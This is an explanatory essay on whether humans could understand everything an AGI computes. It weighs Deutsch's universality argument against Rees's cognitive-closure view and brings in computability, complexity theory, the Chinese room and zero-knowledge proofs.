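# Can humans comprehend everything an AGI could compute?

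## What the question means

An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do the full range of human intellectual work. It could run faster than a human brain and store more information, and some of what it worked out would be new to everyone. Philosophers, physicists and computer scientists disagree about whether people could come to understand all of it.

David Deutsch, the physicist who founded the field of quantum computing, argued on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that memory and speed are the only limits on what a person can understand, and that people can extend both. The opposing view, which Deutsch attributes to Martin Rees, is that human minds cannot form some of the concepts a true theory might need, just as apes cannot form those of quantum mechanics. Philosophers call this cognitive closure. A milder version of the opposing view holds that a large enough difference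 in memory and speed amounts to a difference in kind, even if no concepts are closed to us.

Part of the dispute comes from the wording. "Comprehend" covers several achievements, and one often occurs without the others. The answer also depends heavily on who is supposed to do the comprehending.

### Five achievements under one word

Two examples from school mathematics show the differences. One is the long multiplication 47 × 36. A pupil multiplies 47 by 6 to get 282, then by 30 to get 1,410, and adds the results to get 1,692. The other is Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes (whole numbers above 1 that are divisible only by 1 and themselves). If we multiply together all the primes on any finite list and add 1, the result leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by any prime on the list, so none of them is a factor of it. But every whole number above 1 has at least one prime factor,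 so the list must be missing a prime. Since this is true of any finite list, there are infinitely many primes.

A pupil who works through the multiplication from a memorised recipe is *following every step*. The recipe is an algorithm. *The Church-Turing Thesis*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives four conditions for an algorithm: it has a finite number of exact instructions, it produces a result after finitely many steps, a person with pencil and paper could carry it out, and it demands no insight or ingenuity. Because of the last condition, a person can carry out an algorithm perfectly without knowing why it works. Similarly, a reader can agree to each line of Euclid's proof and still wrongly believe that the product plus 1 is always prime. For example, 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 + 1 is 30,031, which is 59 × 509.

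*Checking* a result means establishing that it is correct, with or without understanding why. If a pupil says that 36 times 47 is 1,692, we can confirm it by dividing 1,692 by 36 to get 47, however the pupil found the answer. A mathematician can also write a formal proof, in which a computer program can check every step. Anyone who trusts the program then has good reason to believe the theorem, even if they have no idea why it is true.

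*Grasping why* is harder. Long multiplication of 47 by 36 works because 36 is 30 plus 6, so thirty-six 47s are thirty 47s plus six 47s. A pupil who sees this can multiply in base eight, or expand (a + b)(c + d), without learning a new recipe. Someone who grasps Euclid's idea can adapt it to show that infinitely many primes leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. They take any finite list of such primes, multiply them together, multiply the result by 4 and subtract 1. The new number also leaves a remainder of 3, so at least one of its prime factors must too, and that factor cannot be on the list.

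Many philosophers judge understanding by what it enables people to do. *Understanding* (2021), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reports that Elgin, de Regt and Wilkenfeld all hold that people who grasp how things are connected can do things that others cannot, such as drawing new inferences. For example, a mechanic who understands engines can make sense of an unfamiliar one and predict how changing one part will affect another. Khalifa replies that these abilities are not special and that ordinary scientific testing already involves them. Either way, the test for understanding is much the same. In this strict sense, to comprehend a result is to grasp its explanation well enough to say why the result holds and to apply the explanation to new cases.

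On that meaning, people could read an AGI's correct explanation of a result and still fail to comprehend the result. Strevens (2024), in *Grasp and Scientific Understanding*, argues that understanding requires a person to grasp the properties that figure in a correct explanation, as well as to possess the explanation. On his account, grasping a property is a matter of being able to recognise instances of it. Philosophers disagree about how far one person can give another understanding by telling them something. Burnyeat held that a speaker cannot pass on understanding the way they pass on a train time. Grimm points out that someone who arrives late and says "traffic" does seem to pass on understanding. His example works because the listener already has the concepts, and the two positions disagree about whether people could always acquire the concepts for an AGI's explanation. Feeling that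 one has understood something is also a poor guide to whether one has. The psychologist Frank Keil argues that people often think they know how a helicopter achieves lift, or how pedals drive a bicycle, and are badly wrong.

*Predicting* what a system will do is different from grasping it, and a person can do either without the other. Someone who has used a pocket calculator for years can predict that it will display the right product without knowing anything about its circuits. Someone who completely grasps Euclid's proof that there is always another prime cannot tell from the proof which prime comes next. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare predictions without explanations to an oracle's prophecies, which people can believe only for reasons outside the prophecy itself, such as the oracle's track record.

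*Rebuilding* means producing the thing from scratch, such as by writing a program that multiplies or reconstructing Euclid's proof from its one idea. Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw on Wilkenfeld and use compression to connect rebuilding and prediction with understanding. On this account, a person understands a set of observations when they have an explanation that is more concise than the data and lets them reproduce the data or predict more. They caution that a zip file is also a compression but does not obviously help anybody understand the original.

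A rebuilt system can also behave identically but work differently. A program that adds up thirty-six 47s one at a time prints 1,692 too. Someone who explained that program as long multiplication would predict every output correctly but be wrong about how the program produced it. In interpretability, the study of what a trained neural network computes internally, Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw the same distinction between explanations that match only a network's outputs and those that also match its intermediate stages. So people might want to comprehend an AGI's results or the AGI itself, and comprehending one does not guarantee comprehending the other.

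### AGI, Turing machines and universal computers

The definition of AGI also matters. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires an AGI to match or exceed a well-educated adult in both its range of mental skills and its ability in each. It measures this with the kinds of test that psychologists use on people, and it treats speed on simple tasks as a separate ability. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the systems evaluated in a 2025 study did not meet that standard. They were strong on knowledge but very weak at storing long-term memories. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects human ability as the standard, arguing that human cognition is not general. The psychologist Steven Pinker has similar doubts. In *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, hosted by Joseph Walker, he described intelligence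 as an algorithm, or a set of them, that does well on some problems and badly on others.

A system that only matched a well-educated adult would, more or less by definition, work out nothing that such an adult could not. The question matters only for a system that exceeds people, and one then has to say how it exceeds them. It could be faster, hold more information, or form ideas that people cannot.

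The theory of what machines can compute began with a description of a human "computer", which in 1936 meant a person who calculated by rote for a living. *On computable numbers, with an application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (Turing, 1936) compared such a person to a simple machine, now known as a Turing machine. The machine has a paper tape divided into squares and reads one square at a time. It is always in one of a finite number of internal conditions. Its current condition and the symbol on the square determine whether it writes or erases a symbol, moves one square left or right, and changes its condition. Turing justified keeping everything finite on the grounds that "the human memory is necessarily limited". The tape makes up for that limit by holding rough notes as well as the answer. A Turing machine multiplying 47 by 36 could keep 282 and 1,410 on its tape, just as the pupil keeps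 them on paper.

Turing then showed how to build one machine that can compute whatever any other Turing machine computes, given a coded description of that machine on its tape. A *universal computer* is a machine of this sort, able to run any program given enough memory and time. Deutsch told Walker that an ordinary computer differs from the ideal only in having finite memory and eventually breaking down. He also stressed that universality means people *can program* the machine for any computation, although it starts with almost none of the knowledge it would need.

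A person with pencil and paper can carry out the instructions of any Turing machine program. If comprehending a computation only meant following its steps, a person with enough time and paper could comprehend everything an AGI could compute. But following steps takes no insight, so the person might not understand the computation. Deutsch prefers to describe a person as a computer program rather than an algorithm in the strict sense, because an algorithm must halt once it has computed the function it was designed for. A physicist who spends a year on an unsolved problem may return with a solution, with nothing, or with the finding that the problem is insoluble. Further argument is therefore needed to get from "people can run any program" to "people can understand any explanation".

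### Where a limit could come from, and whose it would be

Suppose a pupil has to multiply two numbers with a million digits each. Nobody could hold the numbers in mind, which is a limit of *memory*. Writing them on paper solves that problem but leaves a limit of *speed*. The schoolbook method needs about a trillion single-digit multiplications, which would take some 32,000 years at one per second without sleep. The pupil can still understand the method, because it works for the same reason that it works for 47 × 36.

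More time or paper would not overcome a limit of *cognitive capacity*, the range of ideas that a mind can form. For example, a mind that could think about particular numbers but never about "any finite list" could factorise 30,031, find that 59 was missing from its list of primes, and try a longer list. It could repeat this forever without arriving at Euclid's theorem that there are infinitely many primes.

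In practice, it is hard to tell a concept that nobody could learn from one that nobody has yet explained well. Ayonrinde and Jaburi reserve the name *alien concepts* for concepts that matter to a machine's computation and that people could never understand. People might acquire some of the other concepts that a machine uses and they do not already have, with effort or a good translation.

Then there is the matter of who has the limit. It might be one unaided person, or a person with external aids (paper, notation, diagrams, computers, other people), or humanity working over centuries. Turing's model already assumes aids, since it includes the paper. A million people sharing out the trillion small multiplications, at the same rate, could finish them in under twelve days, though none of them would have followed the whole calculation. For the product of two million-digit numbers, the answers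 vary like this:

| | One unaided person | A person with external aids | Humanity over centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow every step | No | No, a lifetime is too short | Only in shares |
| Check the product | No | Yes, with a second program | Yes |
| Grasp why the method works | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Predict the product | Only its last digit and rough size | Yes, by running a program | Yes |
| Rebuild the method | Yes | Yes | Yes |

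The second "no" in the top row assumes that aids don't speed up thought. Deutsch disagrees. He told Patel that if somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking. Patel replied that he doubted anyone could expand the brain's memory and speed so easily.

### Which evidence bears on which reading

"Everything" also sets a strict standard. Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose a conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, that has a strong and a weak form. In the strong form, people can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence in a certain class. In the weak form, they can understand most of it. A single important concept that people could not understand would refute the strong form but might not refute the weak one. Both forms are hard to test as stated because Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't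 define the class, and they don't argue that either form is true. The strong form also assumes that people have plenty of time, good explanations and cognitive tools, so a failure by one unaided person would not count against it.

Much of the evidence is limited in this way. Theorems about computation mostly concern idealised machines with as much memory and time as they need. They can settle what is possible in principle, but they have little bearing on what a mathematician can do in a working life. Experiments on working memory, the few items a person can hold and manipulate in mind at once, measure something close to what an individual can do without help. Even a very low figure would not contradict Deutsch's position, since he already counts memory as a limit. Arguments from evolution address cognitive capacity, which is what he and his opponents disagree about.

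Experiments with trained models can show that a model relies on a pattern that people had missed. They don't establish whether people could learn the pattern. Finding that out requires trying to teach it to them, and even then a failure may only show that the teaching was bad. Computer proofs in mathematics illustrate the difference between checking a result and understanding it, because a program can certify a result that no person has followed from beginning to end. Proposals for brain implants and other enhancements concern people with aids that do not exist yet, so the case for them rests more on argument than on measurement.

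## The argument that memory and speed are the only limits

In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) responds to the worry that people might be to AGIs as insects are to people. He argues that all thinking is computation, and that any computer with a universal set of basic operations can emulate any other. He concludes that human brains can think whatever AGIs can, apart from differences in speed and memory, which technology can even out.

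He gives longer versions in his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) and in his interview with Patel. They have one half about the brain as hardware and another about the software that runs on it. In full, the argument goes like this:

1. A brain is a universal computer, so it can run any program if it has enough memory and time.
2. Any limit that the brain's hardware puts on thought is therefore a limit of memory or speed.
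3. People can extend both with whatever technology an AGI uses.
4. If some kind of thought needs a special part of the brain, that part is itself a computer, and an artificial device could do its job.
5. The software that creates explanations is all-or-nothing. People have it, so they can understand any explanation that anyone can.

Deutsch claims only that people can match any other thinker, not that they can solve every problem. His own exception is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a list of cities. Many instances would take longer than the age of the universe to solve, and an AGI couldn't solve those either.

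### A person calculating on paper

Turing justified comparing a human calculator to a machine by analysing how a person calculates on squared paper. He assumed a finite stock of symbols, because if there were infinitely many, some would look almost identical. The person can also take in only a limited number of squares at a glance. For example, nobody can tell 9999999999999999 from 999999999999999 without looking more than once. Turing also assumed a finite number of "states of mind", because if there were infinitely many, some would be so similar that the person would confuse them. He thought this limit made little difference, because the person can write more symbols on the paper instead of using a more complicated state of mind.

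He then gave a version that doesn't rely on states of mind. A person who stops after every step and forgets everything can still resume if they leave themselves a note explaining how to carry out the next step and write the next note. The note and the marks on the paper determine every later step, so a machine can do the same work.

Turing argued that a machine can do whatever a person can do by rote. Deutsch needs the converse, that a person with enough paper and time can run any machine's program. This is easier to show, because a person can carry out each step of a Turing machine with a pencil, and it follows from computability theory.

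Turing argued that his machines covered anything a person could do "when carrying out a definite method", according to *The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook*. Thinking may involve more than that, since a physicist guessing at a new theory has no definite method. In a 2012 essay on the Oxford Martin School's website, Deutsch argued that a general-purpose computer could emulate anything that physical objects do, in as much detail as we like, given enough time and memory. A brain is a physical object, so some program could do whatever a brain does when it guesses. Deutsch says that this follows from the known laws of physics. It doesn't follow from Turing's theorems alone, and people who think that brains exploit undiscovered physics can reject it. Deutsch finds the idea that brains do so implausible, and says that most researchers in the quantum theory of computation agree.

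### Finite brains and what people can add to them

No brain has unlimited memory, and strictly speaking only a machine with unlimited memory is universal. The difference matters even for simple tasks, such as checking that every opening bracket in a string has a closing partner. A machine reading the string must keep count of how many brackets are open. With three bits of memory it has eight possible states, so at best it can count from zero to seven, and it will fail on a string that opens eight brackets before closing any. More bits raise this limit but don't remove it, whereas a machine that can write on an endless tape can handle any string. Mathematicians class these as different kinds of machine, which gives some support to the view that a limit of quantity can amount to a limit of kind.

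On the other hand, the three-bit machine needs only a fourth bit, not a new idea, to cope with the eighth bracket. Every AGI would be finite as well. Deutsch told Patel that the concept of a universal computer only becomes clear once we separate a shortage of time and memory from a lack of computational capacity. For example, no computer could simulate the whole universe, partly because it would have to simulate itself, but he counts that as a shortage of time and memory. He takes the same view of the possibility that the universe contains only a finite amount of usable matter, which would limit everybody's computing but still let us choose whether to use it for mathematics or music.

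In Turing's analysis, a person can take in only a few squares at a glance, however much paper they have. This limit doesn't affect rote work, because each step involves only a few squares, but it could greatly affect comprehension if understanding why a result holds requires keeping many parts of an explanation in mind at once. In that case, Deutsch's argument would depend on extending the brain itself.

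Deutsch expects the technology that speeds up AGIs to give people more memory and speed too, and he notes that people have used technology to help them think since they invented writing and tallying. Patel reasonably doubts that this would be easy, since engineers can design a computer to accept more memory, but nobody designed the brain to do so. Whether implants could get around this is an engineering question. Universality implies only that no law of computation rules it out, not when it would happen, so an AGI could stay ahead of people for as long as it was easier to upgrade.

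Some of Deutsch's followers think that speed matters less than this suggests. They call themselves critical rationalists, after the philosopher Karl Popper's view that knowledge grows when people guess and then criticise their guesses. *The Critical Rationalist View on Artificial Intelligence*, posted on the forum LessWrong, argues that people don't use all the computing power their brains already have, that they are often held back by ideas that block better ones, and that AGIs would have the same trouble. This is plausible for a scientist who spends a decade on a false assumption, but much less so for a pupil with a trillion small multiplications to do.

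### Running a program without understanding it

Turing's forgetful calculator could finish the whole job without ever knowing what it was for. The philosopher John Searle described a similar situation in a thought experiment. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook written in English. People outside pass him questions in Chinese, and he looks up the characters and copies out the ones the rules give as a reply. His answers read like a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word of them. If the rulebook were an AGI's program and the questions were about physics, the man would be running the program that discovered a theory, but he wouldn't comprehend the theory.

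Searle concluded that no computer understands anything merely by running a program. His opponents replied that the understanding belongs to the whole system of man, rulebook and paper. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook, do all the work in his head and still not know Chinese. The problem for Deutsch remains whoever is right about computers. The question is whether the man understands the physics, and he doesn't, even if the whole system does.

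Searle also regards the computer as one more metaphor for the mind, like the steam engines and telegraph systems that people used to compare it to. Deutsch responds in the Oxford Martin School essay that the universality of computation is a consequence of physics, not a metaphor. If he is right, a program could do everything that a brain does, but that wouldn't help the man in the room understand Chinese.

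A better reply is that Deutsch never thought universal hardware was enough for comprehension, which also takes software that can create explanations. A review of his book on the site The Deep Dish gives the example of a Game Boy, which doesn't write poetry even though a hacker can get it to run any conceivable program. If understanding is something a program does, an AGI that comprehends a theory must be running a program for comprehending it, and a brain could run that program too.

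But a brain can run a program in more than one way. A person could carry it out one step at a time, like the man in the room, without connecting it to anything else they knew. Or it could become part of how they think, so that they could say why the theory holds and notice new cases where it applies. Comprehension requires the program to become part of a person's thinking, and universality guarantees only that they can run it step by step. At present the only way to make it part of their thinking is to learn it, since nobody knows how to load a program into a brain. The LessWrong author thinks that uploading knowledge wouldn't work even for an AGI, which would have to recreate each idea for itself by guessing and criticising.

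Added devices raise the same issue. A physicist who asks a device about every new case and writes down what it displays is like the person in Searle's room, who follows rules without understanding the answers they produce. If the device instead enlarged her memory so smoothly that she could hold an explanation with forty parts in mind, see how they fit together and work out new cases for herself, it would be odd to deny that she comprehended it. She might still be unable to explain it to anyone who lacked the device, just as she couldn't have explained quantum mechanics to herself at the age of five. So even if Deutsch's argument about hardware succeeds, it shows only that people could *become* able to comprehend whatever an AGI does, not that anyone alive today would manage it.

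### Rees's chimpanzee

Martin Rees, the astrophysicist whom Deutsch is answering, argued in *We'll Never Hit Barriers To Scientific Understanding* (2014) that the idea in the title should be retired, because the human intellect "may hit the buffers". In a passage on Gizmodo, he wrote that a unified theory of physics or a full understanding of consciousness might be beyond human brains, just as Einstein's ideas would baffle a chimpanzee.

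In an essay that Brewminate reposted, he calls the limit a hunch and makes two other suggestions. One is that brains and machines alike may be unable to know everything about themselves, which would limit an AGI as much as a person. The other is that the mathematics of space and time may be too hard for physicists. That difficulty might turn out to be a matter of memory and speed. The chimpanzee example is a stronger objection to Deutsch's argument, because more time and paper wouldn't help a chimpanzee understand Einstein.

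Deutsch replies that a chimpanzee lacks a program. He told Patel that someone could probably transfer the program of a human mind into an ape's brain, although this would take intricate changes to its neurons and would be highly immoral. Apes have much less memory than people, but people never use all of theirs at once. Deutsch wasn't using his knowledge of how to play the piano during the interview, for example. On this view, apes can't understand quantum mechanics because they don't have the software that creates explanations. People already have that software, so an AGI couldn't be ahead of people in the way that people are ahead of apes.

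Someone on Rees's side could answer that other beings might have hardware adapted to concepts that ours can't handle. Deutsch discussed this in the interview, along with the similar claim that an AGI could never feel love because love depends on special parts of the human brain. Whatever part of the brain produces love, or mathematical insight, is connected to the rest by electrical signals and chemicals. An artificial device could compute which signals to send and which chemicals to adjust, and the rest of the brain would work the same. So a person born without the ability to love could gain it from such a device.

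If a computer can emulate any part of a brain, this is a good argument that no mental ability has to stay out of reach forever. But making it concedes a lot to Rees. If somebody can't form a concept without the new device, however much memory and time they have, then memory and speed are not their only limits. Deutsch could reply that their brain was already universal and could have emulated the device in software. But the man in the Chinese room emulated a Chinese speaker without learning any Chinese, so emulating the device might not have let them form the concept.

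Rees is also less pessimistic than Deutsch's account of him suggests. In the interview, Deutsch attributes to him the view that no amount of extra brain hardware would help. But in the passage on Gizmodo, Rees adds that the hard questions need not be unanswerable forever, because humans may not be the culmination of evolution. In another passage, which (Roughly) Daily (2017) quoted, he leaves open whether the distant future belongs to organic "post-humans" or to superintelligent machines, and he expects even our remote descendants to face some mysteries. So both men think some successor to present-day people could understand more than we do, but they disagree about whether it would need anything besides more memory and speed.

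In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch replies more bluntly, comparing belief in such limits to belief in the supernatural. In Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?*, a reviewer of the book objected that Rees is the more scientific of the two, since natural selection designed us to reproduce, not to understand black holes. The reviewer also doubted that most physicists understand quantum mechanics, which they accept because it predicts experiments so well. Whether or not those objections hold, the comparison with the supernatural seems unfair. People who attribute a storm to a god's whim give up on explaining it, whereas Rees allows that a correct explanation may exist and that somebody else may understand it.

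### Whether explaining is all-or-nothing

Deutsch calls people *universal explainers*, beings that can create and understand any explanation that can be understood at all. He thinks our ancestors acquired this ability in a *jump to universality*, a small change that turns a limited system into an unlimited one. Number systems are one of his examples. Standard Roman numerals have no symbol above M, so writing a million takes a thousand Ms. With ten digits and the rule that a digit's value depends on its place, we can write any whole number compactly, and no later system could extend that range.

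The LessWrong post gives a reason to think that explaining is similar. People create knowledge by guessing and criticising, and this method isn't tied to particular subjects. A mind that could use it on only some problems would be harder to build than one that could use it on all of them. Manufacturers put general-purpose chips in washing machines for a similar reason. If so, a mind that can create any knowledge at all can create all of it. In a talk, Deutsch and Siskin's *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, Deutsch concluded from this that progress in AI is not progress in AGI.

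Patel offered the counterexample of a cat that climbs onto a countertop and jumps onto a door handle, though it has never seen another cat open a door. The cat seems to have made a guess and tested it. If cats have a bounded form of creativity, humans might have one too, with wider bounds. Deutsch answered that animals cope with new situations all the time without being creative. A wolf chasing a rabbit dodges trees it has never seen because its genes supply a very sophisticated program for turning what it sees into suitable behaviour, and another wolf in its place would do the same. A dog stuck in a bush can only shake itself, as it has no concept of making matters temporarily worse to get out. Deutsch added that no animal can tell a story around a campfire about a narrow escape from a wolf, although this takes less sophisticated programming than running like a wolf.

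This answer depends on distinguishing a very good inherited program from a small amount of creativity, and Deutsch doesn't give a test for that. Commenters on the LessWrong post had the same problem with machines. The author had written that AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, creates no knowledge, since its programmers supplied the creativity. A commenter brought up AlphaZero, a successor that had taught itself Go, chess and shogi from the rules alone. A defender of the post replied that AlphaZero's developers had put in knowledge after all, because they knew self-play works for chess and not for poetry. The defender asked for results in three separate domains. Somebody offered the three games, and the defender then listed architecture, chemistry, poetry and knitting. One critic complained of shifting goalposts. Another commenter described Adam and Eve, two robot scientists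 that formed hypotheses about yeast, tested them in an automated laboratory and discovered new facts about yeast genes.

The two sides had no agreed way to divide credit for an achievement between a machine and its programmers, so the defender could always credit the programmers. That response is harder to defend with more recent systems. The post's author wrote that a program able to learn things like riding a bicycle or posting on LessWrong would already be fully universal. Language models now write forum posts easily. Critical rationalists can respond that the models are universal explainers, that the credit belongs to the people who wrote the text the models learned from, or that the test was a bad one.

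Computability theory can't settle which of them is right, because it has no definition of an explainer. It includes proofs that both universal machines and weaker ones exist, like the machine that counts brackets, but these don't show which kinds of explainer are possible. The LessWrong author admits that critical rationalists can't yet formalise "idea", "explanation" or "criticism". In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch calls it a guess that every true AI would be a general-purpose explainer, and he allows that there could be levels in between.

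### People who differ from one another

If all people are universal explainers, anyone should be able to understand what the cleverest people understand. Patel told Deutsch that 21 to 24 per cent of people in an American literacy survey were at the lowest level, unable to do things like add up a bank deposit slip, and asked whether they could learn about quantum computing. Deutsch said yes, apart from people with damaged brains. He thought that a difficulty affecting a quarter of the population had to be in the software, which on his account includes the ways of thinking that people take from their culture. He mentioned relatives who had to migrate and quickly learned languages they had never wanted to speak. He believes that someone who thinks in terms of pride and fear instead of logic could also come to understand quantum computers, though they would have to learn much more than a language.

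Patel then raised the case of identical twins who grow up in different families. Their IQ scores correlate at about 0.8, which he said is what you would get by testing one person on two different days. Deutsch suggested that adults might unknowingly treat children differently because of some trait that twins share, perhaps in their appearance, and that this treatment might affect IQ. That is possible, but he had no evidence for it. His earlier point that software can be genetic without being immutable is a stronger answer. The twin studies suggest that something inherited affects people's scores in the conditions they live in. But Deutsch's claim is about what a low scorer could learn with excellent teaching and as much time as they wanted, which the studies don't measure.

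Deutsch describes a similar gap between ability and performance in prehistory. He argues that our ancestors could already create explanations before modern humans evolved, since nobody can copy a complex skill like making a campfire without working out what each action is for. Yet for hundreds of thousands of years they invented almost nothing, which Deutsch blames on cultures that punished new ideas rather than on their brains. If he is right, a mind can be fully able to create explanations and hardly ever do so, which makes his view very hard to test on people. When someone fails to learn quantum computing, we can always suppose they had the wrong background, a bad teacher, or too little interest.

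Patel asked what could falsify the theory that all interesting problems are soluble. Deutsch replied that no experiment could, because it is a philosophical theory. He defends it by arguing that every proposed limit he has seen is a bad explanation. In his view, anyone who says something is impossible has to explain why, as logicians did when they proved that some mathematical propositions are undecidable. Saying that a problem may be beyond us isn't enough, since we could say that of any problem. It is reasonable to demand an explanation from Rees, who offers a hunch and an analogy, and equally reasonable to demand one from Deutsch. Turing supported the claim that one machine can run every program by describing the machine. Nobody has described the program that lets people understand every explanation, and Deutsch wrote in the Oxford Martin School essay that no one was close to knowing what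 brains do to understand anything.

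## What theorems say about memory, time and explanation

Deutsch treats a shortage of memory or time as less serious than an inability to understand. Computational complexity theory is the study of how quickly the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow as the problem gets bigger. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson says he thinks philosophers have neglected the subject. He argues that some differences in quantity are so vast that we should regard them as differences in kind too, like the difference between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book.

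The differences Aaronson has in mind are between problems, and the harder problems can be infeasible for people and AGIs alike, so these differences don't support the view that an AGI with far more memory and speed would be a different kind of thinker.

### How the cost of a problem grows

Deutsch himself gives the travelling salesman problem as an example of a problem that can defeat everybody. The obvious way to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities is to measure every tour. With 20 cities there are 19 choices for the first stop after home, 18 for the second, and so on. Multiplying these together and halving the result, because each tour has the same length in both directions, gives about 6 × 10¹⁶ tours. A computer that measured a billion tours per second would finish in just under two years. With 60 cities there are about 7 × 10⁷⁹ tours, and the same computer would need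 about 2 × 10⁶³ years, while the universe is only about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years old.

Michael Held and Richard Karp published a much better method in 1962. Suppose the salesman has left home and visited Paris, Rome and Vienna, ending in Vienna. He may have gone to Paris first or to Rome first, but the shortest way to finish his trip depends only on which cities he has visited and where he is now. So we can keep the shorter of the two routes and forget the other. The Held-Karp method does this for every set of cities and every last stop, starting with the smallest sets and using their stored results for larger ones. For n cities it takes roughly n² × 2ⁿ steps and stores roughly n × 2ⁿ values.

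| | 20 cities | 60 cities |
|---|---|---|
| Possible tours | 6 × 10¹⁶ | 7 × 10⁷⁹ |
| Steps in the Held-Karp method | 4 × 10⁸ | 4 × 10²¹ |
| Values it has to store | 2 × 10⁷ | 7 × 10¹⁹ |
| Distances to add up when checking one tour | 20 | 60 |

With this method, a supercomputer that carried out 10¹⁸ steps per second could finish the 60-city calculation, which would otherwise take hopelessly long, in a little over an hour. But it would have to store so many values that, at eight bytes each, they would fill about 550 million one-terabyte drives.

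Even with this method, each extra city slightly more than doubles the work, so a computer a billion times faster could handle only 88 cities in the time the original took for 60. But in long multiplication, the number of steps grows with the square of the number of digits, so the same speedup lets a computer multiply numbers with over 30,000 times as many digits. A fast AGI would therefore have its biggest lead over people on problems that already have efficient methods, and a much smaller one on problems like the salesman's.

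Complexity theorists call a method efficient if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as n² or n³, and inefficient if the number grows exponentially, like 2ⁿ. Aaronson admits that this definition has odd results, since a method that took 1.00000001ⁿ steps would be faster in practice than one that took n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. He defends it by arguing that it has usually matched what people find feasible.

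The figures for the salesman are also for methods guaranteed to work on any map. Real maps are often easier. In 2006, David Applegate and colleagues found a tour through 85,900 points from a chip-design problem and proved that no shorter one existed. Their software could rule out enormous numbers of tours at once without measuring them. Deutsch is right that some instances are probably out of reach for everyone, but we can't tell which from the number of cities alone.

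### Finding an answer and checking it

Suppose somebody gives us a tour of 60 cities and says that it is under 10,000 kilometres long. We can check this by hand in a few minutes, by adding up the 60 distances and making sure that every city appears, even if finding the tour took a supercomputer. But nobody knows a method that quickly confirms, for every map, that a tour is the *shortest* one.

P is the class of problems that a computer can solve efficiently, and NP is the class whose solutions it can check efficiently. Deciding whether there is a tour under a given length is *NP-complete*, meaning that an efficient method for it would yield an efficient method for every problem in NP. Almost all complexity theorists assume that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it. If such a method existed, Aaronson says, it would be as if everybody who could appreciate a great symphony could also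 compose one.

The same gap appears in simple arithmetic. Aaronson borrows an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who points out that most of us can quickly confirm that 43 × 37 is 1,591 but would struggle to find the prime factors of 1,591, even though the same fact answers both questions. Aaronson suggests that much of what we call knowledge is having a method that answers a family of questions in a reasonable time. On this view, a person can know how to multiply without knowing how to factorise, although one operation reverses the other.

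In a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, the logician Kurt Gödel considered the problem of deciding whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols. A computer could try every possible string, but if n were 1,000, the universe would decay into black holes and radiation long before it finished. Gödel noted that with an efficient method, machines could take over mathematicians' work on yes-or-no questions, apart from choosing the axioms. If there is no such method, even an AGI can't reliably find every short proof. When it does find one, the effort people need to check it depends on the proof's length, not on how hard it was to find.

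Aaronson sees no reason to think that people have a special talent for NP-complete problems. If we could solve them efficiently, we should also be able to factorise enormous numbers, and we are worse at that than computers are. He allows that people might do better in particular cases where spotting a pattern gives the answer. For example, it is obvious to us that 1,001 pigeons can't fit into 1,000 holes with at most one in each. When he wrote, standard programs for solving logic puzzles would try one arrangement after another, taking an exponential number of steps. Mathematicians have proved that large classes of such programs can't avoid this.

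Counting the pigeons and the holes gives an explanation short enough for anyone to grasp, and it makes the search unnecessary. An AGI might find many more shortcuts like this. We can't determine from complexity theory whether people could understand all of them, but it gives us reason to expect that an AGI would need them too, since it couldn't rely on searching either.

### Questioning a more powerful prover

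People can sometimes check a claim even when its known proofs are too long for anyone to read. Aaronson explains how with a story about Merlin, a wizard with unlimited computing power whom nobody should trust, and Arthur, a king with ordinary abilities. Merlin has two graphs, each made of about 10,000 dots with lines joining some of them. He claims that they are really different, so that no rearrangement of the dots would turn one into the other. There are far too many rearrangements to list, so Arthur tests him like this:

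1. Arthur tosses a coin in private to choose one of the graphs.
2. He shuffles its dots and shows Merlin the result.
3. Merlin has to say which graph it came from.

If the graphs are different, Merlin can always tell which one was shuffled. If they are the same graph with its vertices relabelled, the shuffled copy gives him no clue, and he can only guess. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is less than one in a million.

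By the end, Arthur has excellent reason to believe Merlin, but he has no idea what makes the graphs different. From each answer he learned only which graph he had picked, which he already knew. He can't use the answers to convince somebody else, because that person might suspect that he and Merlin had agreed on them beforehand. Computer scientists call this a *zero-knowledge* proof. It depends on the physical assumption that Merlin can't see the coin, since he could cheat if he did.

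Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson, who devised this test, also showed that, under a standard assumption about encryption, every ordinary mathematical proof has a zero-knowledge version of about the same length. Someone who had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers, could use such a version to convince the experts without revealing the proof. An AGI could do the same, and the experts would have checked that the theorem was true without understanding why.

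The theorem IP = PSPACE describes how far this kind of questioning can go by stating that two classes of problems are the same. IP is the class of problems that an efficient checker with access to random numbers can settle by questioning an all-powerful prover. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it takes exponential time. One of Aaronson's examples of a PSPACE problem is playing the board game Hex perfectly on a board of any size.

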